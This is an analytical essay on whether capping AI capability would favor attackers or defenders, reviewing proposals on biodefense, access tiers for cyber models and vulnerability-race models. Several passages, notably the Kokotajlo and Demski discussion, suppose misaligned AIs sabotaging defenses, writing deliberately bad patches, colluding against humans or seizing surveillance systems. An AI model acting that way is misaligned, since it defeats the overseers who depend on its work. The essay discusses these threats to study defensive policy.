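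There is little evidence for this endgame. Buterin extrapolates a falling rate of bugs per thousand lines of code from a survey compiled by an AI research tool, and he assumes top-quality security techniques. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts. The reasoning about developers who check first doesn't depend on the trend, but it applies better to new releases than to old software that nobody maintains.

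The third threat Buterin discusses is persuasion, since an AI that could talk people out of defending themselves wouldn't have to break any defenses. He wants people to have AI models that run on their own devices and serve their interests, so that a person facing a superintelligent persuader has an almost equally capable adviser. He also wants a less centralized information system.

Buterin therefore concludes that protection should "armor the sheep" more than "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting wolves means watching everyone to stop attackers before they act. He worries that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack, which would be much harder to do with air filters and verified code spread over millions of buildings and machines.

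Buterin's argument doesn't transfer unchanged to a ceiling, because he assumes both sides keep advancing. He answers doubts about secure software by pointing out that *AI 2027* has 100 million superintelligent copies available, and that if they can't write secure code, they can't be as powerful as the scenario claims. A supporter of the ceiling can't use this reply. Buterin's more futuristic protections, such as a wearable device that prints and injects treatments for new infections, may also be beyond human-level AI. But a ceiling would rule out Consensus-1, and many of his simpler protections were already in development in 2025.

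Buterin also supports slowing superintelligence, and would rather it arrive in 30 years than in 10, and in 10 than in 3. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware as the least intrusive way to slow it. He thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. A ceiling that holds would prevent such a lead, but a military exemption might create one, and Buterin warns that armed forces will push hard to be exempt.

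### Who would build the defenses

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees with much of it, including that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous. His main objection is that nobody independent may be left to build Buterin's defenses by the time they are needed. The darker ending of *AI 2027*, in which the leading companies' AIs are misaligned, doesn't cover what happens to their rivals, but Kokotajlo imagines that the leaders absorb them, team up with them or crush them during 2028. He thinks a trustworthy AI six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger one could think of a plan the weaker one had missed or sabotage its work. In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski similarly argues that if the best AIs are all allied against humans, they can fail to invent the crucial defense or produce a poor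 version of it.

Tom Davidson, another commenter, replies that six months matters little when physical defenses take years to roll out. He also suggests that human experts could draw up their own list of promising defenses and get suspicious if the AI left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubts this would work because the AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. He thinks its overseers would never agree on whether this was sabotage or an honest difference of opinion.

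Most of Kokotajlo's objection depends on a rapid and uneven rise to superintelligence, which a working ceiling would prevent. If no system can pull far ahead, a six-month lead in development may give little or no advantage in ability. A misaligned expert-level AI could still write a bad patch on purpose, but human experts could, at least in principle, understand the patch, and AIs from other developers could check it too. Two concerns weaken this second safeguard. Demski points out that companies train their AIs in similar ways on similar data, and Lukas Finnveden, also on LessWrong, warns that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against humans.

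Kokotajlo also disagrees about whether to protect potential victims or stop attackers, and would decide case by case. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, for example, because they couldn't give everyone body armor. Deciding case by case also seems right under a human-level ceiling. It may be easier to watch the few companies that make synthetic DNA than to install filters in every building, but software updates can protect millions of machines at once.

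### Why nobody built them earlier

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, gave the most awkward reply, though he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay and was responding to a general hope that defensive AI would stay ahead. After reports that chatbots had drawn some users into delusions, he asked where the AI was that could talk people out of them: "Why was it not *already* built, beforehand?" He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to end research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in fast defenses. Discussing Buterin's filters, a commenter called Viliam similarly guessed that less than 1 percent of people would be prepared when the attack came.

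The question is about what people do, so a ceiling on what AI can do doesn't answer it. But one missing product is weak evidence for a general rule, and defenses that worked in advance attract little notice. Cryptographers, for example, have already standardized replacements for the encryption that future quantum computers could break. They knew the form of the threat years ahead, and a fairly small group could do much of the design work. A ceiling would likewise make AI threats more predictable, but it would help less with protections that depend on millions of separate owners.

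Kapoor and Narayanan offer a political explanation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The president can restrict a few AI companies with a single decision, but resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm, needs Congress to provide money, agencies to coordinate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to act. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the US government has become bad at this kind of policymaking because too many people can block a decision. Private money has started to arrive, but money alone won't solve the problem of coordination. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*.

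Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless want to make resilience the main response. They set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already described resilience as society's ability to keep repeating a cycle of adaptation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announces a new research organization, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that work regardless of who has the models. Examples in the Knight essay include AI-assisted security testing for schools and hospitals, rewards for reporting flaws in products beyond those of tech companies, and tighter tracking of dangerous biological materials.

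Their general theory is that institutions absorb new technology slowly, which limits how fast AI can change society. But they acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organization to adopt AI. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a year to budget for it, approve it and train staff. This is perhaps the best argument for a ceiling in their work, because it means rapid progress favors the side with less bureaucracy.

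They would probably not draw that conclusion. They regard a government intervention as extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who didn't cause them, or bypasses normal democratic processes. A ceiling would do at least the first two. They also think governments can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for a few months at most, so the adaptation buffer (the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability) is too short to rely on. Toner similarly argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a serious attempt to prevent the spread of capable models would fail and would damage freedom. Still, Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

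The main counterargument in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is that AI will soon start to improve itself and become so capable that present-day estimates of its limits will no longer matter. A ceiling would forbid that, so resilience is a more convincing plan with a ceiling than without one, even though the best-known advocates of resilience want to avoid heavy restrictions on AI.

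### Whether the balance shifts at all

Some people doubt that new technology changes the balance between offense and defense much. Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the rate of death in war has shown no clear long-run trend since 1400, even though armies went from swords to airstrikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and hackers have not overrun the internet. Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. A state that conquers territory has to hold it, and hackers have to protect their own machines, so each side has reasons to develop both kinds of technology.

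*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths are a poor measure of the balance, because a strong defense can make wars longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. Territory may be a better measure, and its trend is clear. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than the four largest powers could have held in prehistory. The deadliest wars have also become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world were unknown before 1600 and have since occurred several times a century. A commenter replies that earlier wars may have been just as destructive locally (the English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population) but didn't all happen at once. Low losses online are also ambiguous evidence, because people avoid putting valuable things where they can't protect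 them.

A temporary advantage can also be enough for conquest, even if the balance later returns to normal. Tabarrok's mechanism could fail in the conflict that matters most, one with a misaligned AI, because an AI doesn't breathe or catch biological viruses and so might not have to defend itself against its own weapons.

Even if Tabarrok is right, the argument gives only modest support to a ceiling. If advances in technology barely shift the balance between offense and defense, stopping them would barely shift it either, so defenders would lose little under a ceiling but wouldn't gain much. The outcome also depends on when the freeze begins. If attackers had a temporary advantage then, the inventions that would normally have ended it might require AI more capable than the ceiling allows, and defenders would have to close the gap by deploying what they already had.

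## The view that access limits and defensive exemptions matter more than parity

A ceiling limits how capable AI may become, but it doesn't determine who may use AI or for what. Attackers and defenders therefore need not have equally capable AI, although both of the previous views assume they will. Governments and companies could try to keep the most dangerous abilities away from likely attackers. They could also exempt some superhuman defensive systems from the ceiling. Either policy would give defenders abilities that attackers lack.

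### Keeping the tools from attackers

Under Plan A, companies publish their algorithms and let outsiders use and examine their models. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", which are the numbers a model learns in training, without which no one can run it. The plan keeps the weights private for two reasons. First, a covert project that obtained a frontier model could use it to attempt an intelligence explosion, and the scenario's default trajectory has only two months between TED-AI and superintelligence. Second, anyone with the weights can easily undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

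Plan A's main example of misuse is biological. Terrorists might use a highly capable open-weight model to design mirror life or another world-ending weapon. Plan A recommends substantial biological defenses but strongly prefers prevention to mitigation, because it considers bioweapons very offense-dominant. This preference qualifies Alexander's statement that Plan A's AIs are available to everyone, since an AI that anyone could ask for help with a vaccine should still refuse to help with a weapon.

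This protection also depends on control of the chips, because a group with enough computing power could use the public algorithms to train its own model without the refusals.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a broader case for nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states. It proposes a rule for dual-use technology (technology useful for both attack and defense). If the technology favors defense, it should spread widely. If it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe, governments should limit its spread. If it favors offense but the harm would stay local, whether to limit it is debatable.

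They argue that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and in critical infrastructure. A pathogen multiplies while researchers are still working on a treatment. Power and water companies often can't install software fixes, because their systems must run without interruption, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version. Software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. The rule is therefore hard to apply to a general tool for finding software flaws, which might favor defenders of browsers and attackers of power grids.

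Under the strategy, sellers of advanced chips would need licenses, and the chips could report their location and shut down if someone smuggled them. Companies would guard model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, and an international agreement would ban the release of models that match expert virologists at virology. Pathogen researchers could get access to sensitive abilities by proving who they are and why they need them.

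Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy that accepts something close to parity between the United States and China but denies it to terrorists. They think that securing weights against the best intelligence services could take years and would drive away foreign researchers on whom American companies rely. Their strategy also doesn't depend on a ceiling. They doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium, since militaries want the capabilities that would trigger one, and they expect states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. An enforced ceiling could still be combined with their access limits, because it would restrain the states that can train frontier models while the limits restrained everyone else.

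### Anthropic's tiers of access

Anthropic already restricts its most capable cybersecurity models, the Mythos class. It first offered them in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Cyber Security News reports that the project includes about 200 organizations.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out a system of three tiers that the company introduced in October:

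| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analyzing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorized practice attacks, building tools and exploits for them | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | 25 |

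Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. Applicants for the higher tiers must provide stronger evidence, including background checks on staff, and the US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. All tiers forbid extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Most participants must let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse.

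A defender can also benefit from a model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't tell the model to write an attack, and a person has to approve each fix. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model.

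The general public gets a more restricted version, Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that it blocks some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes users who ask about those subjects to another model. Such blocks have to be precise as well as strong, because a hospital's security team and an intruder can ask the same question.

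### Aguirre's case for powerful tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would let some AI systems exceed human ability. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes barring AI that combines high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (working across many subjects) and high intelligence (doing intellectual tasks well). Developers could still build powerful systems that lack at least one of these. For example, a self-driving car acts on its own but only drives, and an "oracle" might know about everything but only answer questions. Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI and compares them to a chainsaw, and the barred systems to a pet tiger. He doesn't claim that all Tool AI is safe.

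Hard caps on computing power would back up this rule, starting at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running it. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would be liable for any harm those systems caused, even if the developers weren't negligent. Those who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would face ordinary liability.

The caps leave plenty of room for narrow systems. AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Aguirre also suggests that a developer could use half its allowed computing power for general training and half for a specialty, producing a system that is superhuman in one field and nearly human elsewhere. This system would exceed a ceiling on ability at each task but might stay under a ceiling on overall ability.

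Aguirre wants governments to fund defensive tools, including a national effort to have AI rewrite existing software in a form that people can prove secure. But he concedes that the three properties are hard to keep apart. Someone could turn a capable oracle into an agent with a simple program that repeatedly queries the oracle for the next step and carries it out.

Carlsmith agrees that narrow or less independent systems could provide many of the benefits of more dangerous ones, but guesses that "the trade-offs here will bite harder" than Aguirre hopes. Aguirre's own discussion of self-driving cars partly supports this doubt. A car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough for people to trust it, even though driving looks like a narrow task. A tool that designs vaccines might likewise fail in unusual cases because it has too little knowledge of medicine or manufacturing.

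Under a human-level ceiling, people and expert-level general AI could supply much of this missing knowledge. Carlsmith's doubt therefore matters most for defenses that need superhuman judgment across several fields at once. Carlsmith also regards Tool AI as a temporary stage, because permanently giving up the main benefits of superintelligence could be catastrophic. This objection is weaker against a ten-year ceiling.

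### Four candidates for an exemption

Aguirre designed his three-part test mainly to prevent loss of control, so a system can pass it and still be a useful weapon. He acknowledges this in a note, where he writes that an expert virology AI should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. Exemptions must therefore also account for what attackers could do with a system's output. The table gives rough assessments of four possible defensive systems.

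| System | Does its output help attackers? | Does it need general reasoning? | Does building it push past the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastewater anomaly detector | Very little | No | No |
| Program that proves code correct | Little | Partly | Possibly |
| Flaw finder | Yes | The strongest do | Probably |
| Predictor of viral traits | Yes | No | Only in one narrow skill |

A wastewater anomaly detector is the easiest of the four to exempt. It compares the genetic material in sewage from week to week and raises an alarm when something unfamiliar becomes more common. An attacker learns little from the alarm except that someone has noticed. The detector itself is riskier to share, since an attacker with a copy could check whether a planned pathogen would set it off. A health agency can avoid this by running the detector privately and publishing only the alarms. The detector doesn't need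 general reasoning, because scientists or human-level AI can judge whether an alarm is real.

AI could automate formal verification, which means proving that code meets its specification, and a small, separate program could check every step of the proof. This is a major advantage under a ceiling, because people can rely on the proof without trusting the AI that found it. People still have to review the specification, because a proof is of little use if the specification leaves out something important. Attackers gain little from a finished proof, although a failed attempt to prove code correct may point them to a flaw.

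Training the prover to find proofs that no mathematician could find may also teach it to reason well about other things, such as how to break a widely used cipher or design a better AI. The operator could refuse to run such problems, but someone who stole the prover could still run them. Inspectors would need to test the prover on unrelated tasks before exempting it.

A flaw finder's list of ways into a system is as useful to an intruder as to the owner. Anthropic's scanning service deals with this by examining only code that the customer owns. That works less well for open-source software, because everyone already has the code. Even a published fix can show attackers the flaw in machines that haven't installed it. Some flaw finders are narrow, such as fuzzers, which bombard software with odd inputs, but the strongest are general models. Exempting general models would also undermine Plan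 A's safeguards, which depend on the AIs being too poor at hacking to escape. An exemption for narrow tools like fuzzers would be easier to justify.

A predictor of viral traits uses a virus's genetic sequence to estimate how easily the virus would spread or evade immunity. Health agencies could use it to decide which new variant to prepare for, but an attacker could use the same estimates to choose among designs. The predictor is narrow and passive, and it might need little computing power, so it could pass Aguirre's three-part test and stay far below his caps. Yet its misuse could kill more people than misuse of any of the other three systems. A few trusted laboratories could run it on samples from real patients and publish only which variants look worrying. However, its small size would make it easier to steal, and a skilled team might be able to build its own.

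A ceiling on general ability would therefore restrict the strongest flaw finders but might not cover the predictor at all. Rules for the predictor would have to govern who can use it, however high the ceiling is.

### Leaks, theft and rediscovery

Restricted access can fail quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum started using Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026).

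A company can cut off intruders using a model on its servers, but it can't do much about someone who has copied the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes this point about models whose developers release the weights. Nobody can recall these models, and users can get around their safeguards. A single theft of an exempt superhuman system's weights could give attackers an ability that the ceiling denies to almost all defenders.

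Attackers may also get similar abilities without stealing anything. VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports that Anthropic expected models with Mythos-level hacking skills to become more common within six to twelve months. A ceiling doesn't remove this problem, because others can still build models that reach it.

Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause reduces overall work on AI capabilities, although automated research could speed them up. Aguirre thinks any level of AI capability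 people reach will probably spread in the long run. Access limits might therefore give defenders a head start of a few years, which defenders would need to use to build protections that still work after the capability spreads.

### Power over who gets protected

Whoever grants access also gains power. Axios describes AI companies as a new power center in cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Under a ceiling, a license for an exempt system would be even more valuable, since its holder would have an ability that nobody else could legally develop. A government or company with the only superhuman system for finding software flaws could use it against rivals as well as for defense.

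Releasing the weights would prevent this kind of control. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be the user's property, but adds that they let criminals use it without a gatekeeper. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic, which makes its money from closed models, says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

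Aguirre doubts that open models would do much to spread power, since free operating systems haven't ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google. He prefers AI from public or nonprofit developers, and personal AI assistants with a duty to put their users' interests first. But a public developer of an exempt system would still have to decide who could use it.

Carlsmith suggests separating the power to approve AI from the power to use it. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies planes without building any. This separation is harder between rival countries, because neither would trust an international body to keep its technical secrets from the other. If an American laboratory got an exemption for a system that finds security flaws, China might see it as permission to build a weapon. Plan A's research transparency would let both countries inspect the project, which might reassure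 them. But that openness would be risky for a system that predicts the traits of viruses, because other people could copy it from the published research.

### Defenders left outside

Any vetting system will turn away some people it should admit. On an earlier version of its program page, Anthropic said it expected to wrongly decline some eligible applicants and to block some legitimate work by approved ones. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access but has no recognized accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. High demand has pushed review times for this tier past the two-week target. Most exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure, and an attacker with an open-weight or stolen model doesn't have to wait for approval.

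Government restrictions can shut defenders out too. A notice on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces that export controls on Mythos 5 have ended and that a set of American organizations has access again. A hospital that relies on such a model could lose part of its protection because of a trade dispute.

Sharing a restricted model's results would reduce these drawbacks. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software, and any hospital can install the resulting fixes without qualifying for access to the model. But many of a hospital's weaknesses come from its own settings, accounts and old equipment, which an outside group may never examine.

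Access limits therefore make more sense in biology than in cybersecurity. A few laboratories can design a vaccine for the whole world, so restricting a virology model to them excludes few of the people who would use it for protection. In cybersecurity, almost every organization has its own systems to secure, so Saxe's case for giving defenders the best tools is much stronger.

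## Does equal AI on both sides favor attack or defense?

Where access limits fail or nobody imposes them, a ceiling leaves attackers and defenders with equally capable AI. Which side this helps may depend on how capable that AI is. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gave the best-known argument for this in their 2019 paper *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*. They modeled a ground invasion and a search for software flaws, and found in both that when the two sides multiplied their investment by the same factor, the increase helped the attacker at first and the defender later.

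### Why attackers gain first

Suppose an invader can cross a border at any of ten points. It loses two tanks for every defending tank it meets, and at most 100 tanks can usefully fight at one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its tanks evenly.

Suppose the defender spreads its tanks evenly across ten points, each defending tank stops two invading tanks, and at most 100 tanks can attack any one point. If each side has 100 tanks, the invader sends all of them to one point, meets 10 defenders, and gets 80 tanks through. If each side has 300, the invader sends 100 tanks to each of three points, loses 60 at each, and gets 120 through. If each side has 500, the defender has 50 tanks at every point, and no invaders get through. The attacker benefits from gaps in the defense until the defender has enough tanks to fill them.

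In the software model, the attacker looks for flaws that the defender hasn't found. When each side has found only a few, they are unlikely to have found the same ones, so the attacker can use most of those it finds. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the attacker is unlikely to find one that the defender missed.

For simplicity, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries of software flaws are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the contest, and that each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort until none are left. They report that allowing for related discoveries or diminishing returns doesn't change the basic pattern. They also assume a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender finds it, which leaves out the work of fixing it.

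The pattern holds only if, among other things, a defender who spends enough can cover every point of attack. That is probably not true of missile defense. If each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of stopping its missile, about 5 of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors, and about 50 of 100 get past 100. Adding interceptors wouldn't eventually block every missile, because they would get in one another's way, so equal growth on both sides would help the attacker indefinitely.

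### An example with 100 flaws

In an illustrative example, a program has N = 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender fixes each one first with probability d. If these events are independent, the attacker can exploit an average of N·a·(1 − d) flaws.

When both sides have equal AI, a and d are equal. If both are 0.1, 9 flaws stay open. The number rises to 25 at 0.5, then falls to 9 at 0.9 and about 1 at 0.99.

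The level at which a ceiling freezes AI therefore matters a great deal. A freeze at 0.5 would hold defenders at the worst point on the curve. Freezes at 0.1 and 0.9 would leave the same number of flaws open, but the freeze at 0.1 would prevent a rise to 25, while the one at 0.9 would prevent a fall toward zero.

However, a and d could rise even under a ceiling on AI quality, because either side could run more copies or run the same model again. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten small, cheap models look for 95 real flaws that their company's AI system had already found. On average, one pass found 68 percent of the flaws that the same model found in four. Over a freeze of several years, both a and d might rise close to 1 for every flaw that expert-level AI can find.

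### When both sides find the same flaws

If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will probably find more of the same flaws than they would by chance. Suppose each side finds 50 of 100 flaws, and the defender scans first and fixes everything it finds. If the searches are independent, the attacker finds about 25 flaws that the defender missed. If the defender has already found 80 percent of what the attacker finds, that number falls to 10, and if both sides find exactly the same flaws, it falls to zero. Overlap matters much less if each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws, because the defender then leaves only 10 for the attacker to find.

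The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued that finding and fixing a flaw achieves little because an attacker is unlikely to rediscover it. Garfinkel and Dafoe later concluded that more overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find would favor defenders. They suggest that highly optimized tools may overlap more in what they find than human searchers do.

AI seems to have made rediscovery more common. Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba are reported more than once. He was adding to another developer's account of independent groups reporting the same flaws after using language models.

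In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) compared 24 combinations of models and supporting software in a controlled test on a real program whose flaws were not yet public. They ran each combination twice and confirmed 265 security flaws in total. For a given model, 35 to 83 percent of the flaws found in at least one run appeared in both. If an attacker and a defender each ran the same model once and found equal numbers of flaws, the defender would catch about 52 to 91 percent of the flaws the attacker found.

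Different models overlap less in the flaws they find. In the same study, the best combination found only 60.4 percent of the flaws over its two runs, and 14.3 percent of the flaws were found by only one model. *ExploitGym* (2026) tested a later step, turning known flaws into working attacks. Two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both succeeded on 91 targets, Mythos alone on another 56, and GPT-5.5 alone on another 26. An attacker who uses several models could therefore get past a defender who relies on one.

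Defenders can also mix models without spending much. Simecek and colleagues found 70 of the 95 flaws in their study for $66 by splitting twelve passes among three cheap models. Four passes with the best single model found 65 and cost $128.

Overlap also seems to be highest for familiar kinds of flaw. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) repeated the same scans five times and compared the results with those of a conventional scanner their company sells. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 other reports appeared only once. Some of those 80 may be false alarms, but the rest are the kind of flaw an attacker might find and a defender miss.

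Similar models can also have the same blind spots. When given a short briefing on the code, all ten models in HoF-Bench found the same 21 of the 95 flaws, and all ten missed another 11. Attackers can't use the permitted models to find a flaw that all of those models miss. Shared blind spots are more dangerous when AI also writes the software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a defender trained on the same kind of code as the model that wrote a program will tend to overlook the same cases as that model. An attacker with a different model might notice them.

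### Finding flaws without fixing them

The defender's probability d is the chance of finding a flaw multiplied by the chance of then fixing it before an attacker uses it. Suppose the attacker and defender each find 90 percent of 100 flaws, and the defender fixes 60 percent of the ones it finds in time. Then d is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and about 41 of the flaws the attacker finds stay open. Perfecting the defender's search would lower that number only to 36, while keeping the same search and fixing 90 percent of the flaws it finds in time would lower it to about 17.

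This limit applies even if the defender has already found every flaw that the attacker will find. Of the attacker's 90 discoveries, 40 percent remain unfixed, which is again 36.

Defenders who fix flaws slowly can also miss the later gains. The table shows how many of the 100 flaws stay open when both sides find the same share of them independently.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Fixes 90% | Fixes 60% | Fixes 40% |
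|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 35 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 41 | 58 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 40 | 60 |

If defenders fix every vulnerability they find, better shared AI eventually helps them greatly. If they fix 60 percent of what they find, raising the share of vulnerabilities each side discovers from 50 to 99 percent leaves defenders slightly worse off. If they fix less than half, every improvement in discovery helps attackers. This is why *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that the scaling result is a poor guide for "trailing-edge organizations", which invest very little in security.

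Equal access to AI doesn't guarantee equal skill at attack and defense. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models attacked and repaired software in five nonpublic environments. The models scored higher on repair in two environments and higher on attack in three. Fixes that stopped the original attack failed against another one in 92 of 524 tests.

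Direct contests between AI agents also suggest a modest difference. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 of them, in which defending agents patched 54.3 percent of flaws and attacking agents gained initial access 28.3 percent of the time. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders counted as successful only if they also kept the system running and prevented every intrusion. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to show that, because a real advantage for either side could easily go undetected.

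### A race with a longer course for defenders

In practice, fixing a flaw is a race against attackers, though the 100-flaw example treats it as a fixed probability. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the steps in this race. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and better AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

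When the researchers upgraded both sides from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's expected losses barely changed, falling from 13.8 to 13.2 in the model's units. Giving Mythos to the defender while the attacker still had the previous model cut those losses to about 9.5.

Landolt and colleagues estimate that with GPT-4o, an attacker would need about 39 weeks on average to have a working exploit for a single flaw, and a defender would need about 35 to ship a patch. With Mythos, the attacker needs about 7 weeks and the defender about 10. The attacker now tends to finish first, mainly because writing exploits sped up more than writing patches. Users then take up to nine more weeks to install the patch, a delay the researchers assume AI doesn't shorten.

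On these assumptions, the height of a ceiling would matter less than in the 100-flaw example, because installation is too slow for defenders to close nearly all the flaws in time. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the success rates are estimates from GPT-5.1 playing a panel of five experts, and nobody has measured them. Human-level AI might also speed up installation.

### Flaws that keep arriving

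A fixed list of 100 flaws would suit only a program that nobody changes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that companies add functions, suppliers change their code, and even security fixes can introduce new weaknesses.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue, which a flaw joins when someone creates or discovers it and leaves when someone patches or exploits it. In one example, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit about 2.1. When AI makes arrivals, attack and defense each four times faster, the queue stays the same length, but attackers exploit about 8.2 flaws per unit of time.

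Attackers exploit 41 percent of flaws in both cases, so the rise in the number exploited is not strong evidence that equal AI favors them. The number rises because AI has also quadrupled the number of flaws arriving. If defense sped up and arrivals didn't, defenders could clear the queue. In another of the paper's examples, where defenders could patch twice as many flaws as arrived, attackers exploited fewer than 1 in 300.

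Under a ceiling, discoveries of flaws in old code would slow down once AI had found most of the ones it could. But AI would still write new code, and different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that three models wrote from identical prompts, and found only three flaws that were unique to one model. If thousands of companies ask AI for similar programs, an attacker who finds a flaw in one may be able to use it against many, though a defender who knows the pattern could also search for it everywhere.

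Faster discovery alone isn't enough for defenders. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), too many reports overload the people who decide which flaws to fix first, and the growing backlog makes break-ins more likely. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that when attacker activity keeps growing, the expected number of successful attacks stays finite only if discovery and patching both grow faster than that activity. A ceiling on AI wouldn't stop attacker activity from growing, since attackers could still run more copies of their AI each year.

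### When one flaw is enough

If an attacker needs only one flaw, the average number of open flaws can make defenders look safer than they are. At a = d = 0.99, an average of about one of the 100 flaws stays open, but the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. To get that chance below 10 percent, both probabilities would have to reach about 0.999.

Other attacks need several open flaws. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. If each of the 100 flaws has a 0.99 chance of being closed, the chance that four or more stay open is about 2 percent. This difference in how many flaws an attack needs is one reason Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI favors offense in cyberspace.

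A defender also has to watch many systems at once, against an attacker who adapts. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker whose AI both strengthens its attacks and weakens existing defenses, for instance by learning to evade a detector. A defender who spreads a fixed effort across more and more systems loses nearly all effectiveness on each one. But if what the defender learns on one system carries over fully to detection on the others, the number of systems no longer matters.

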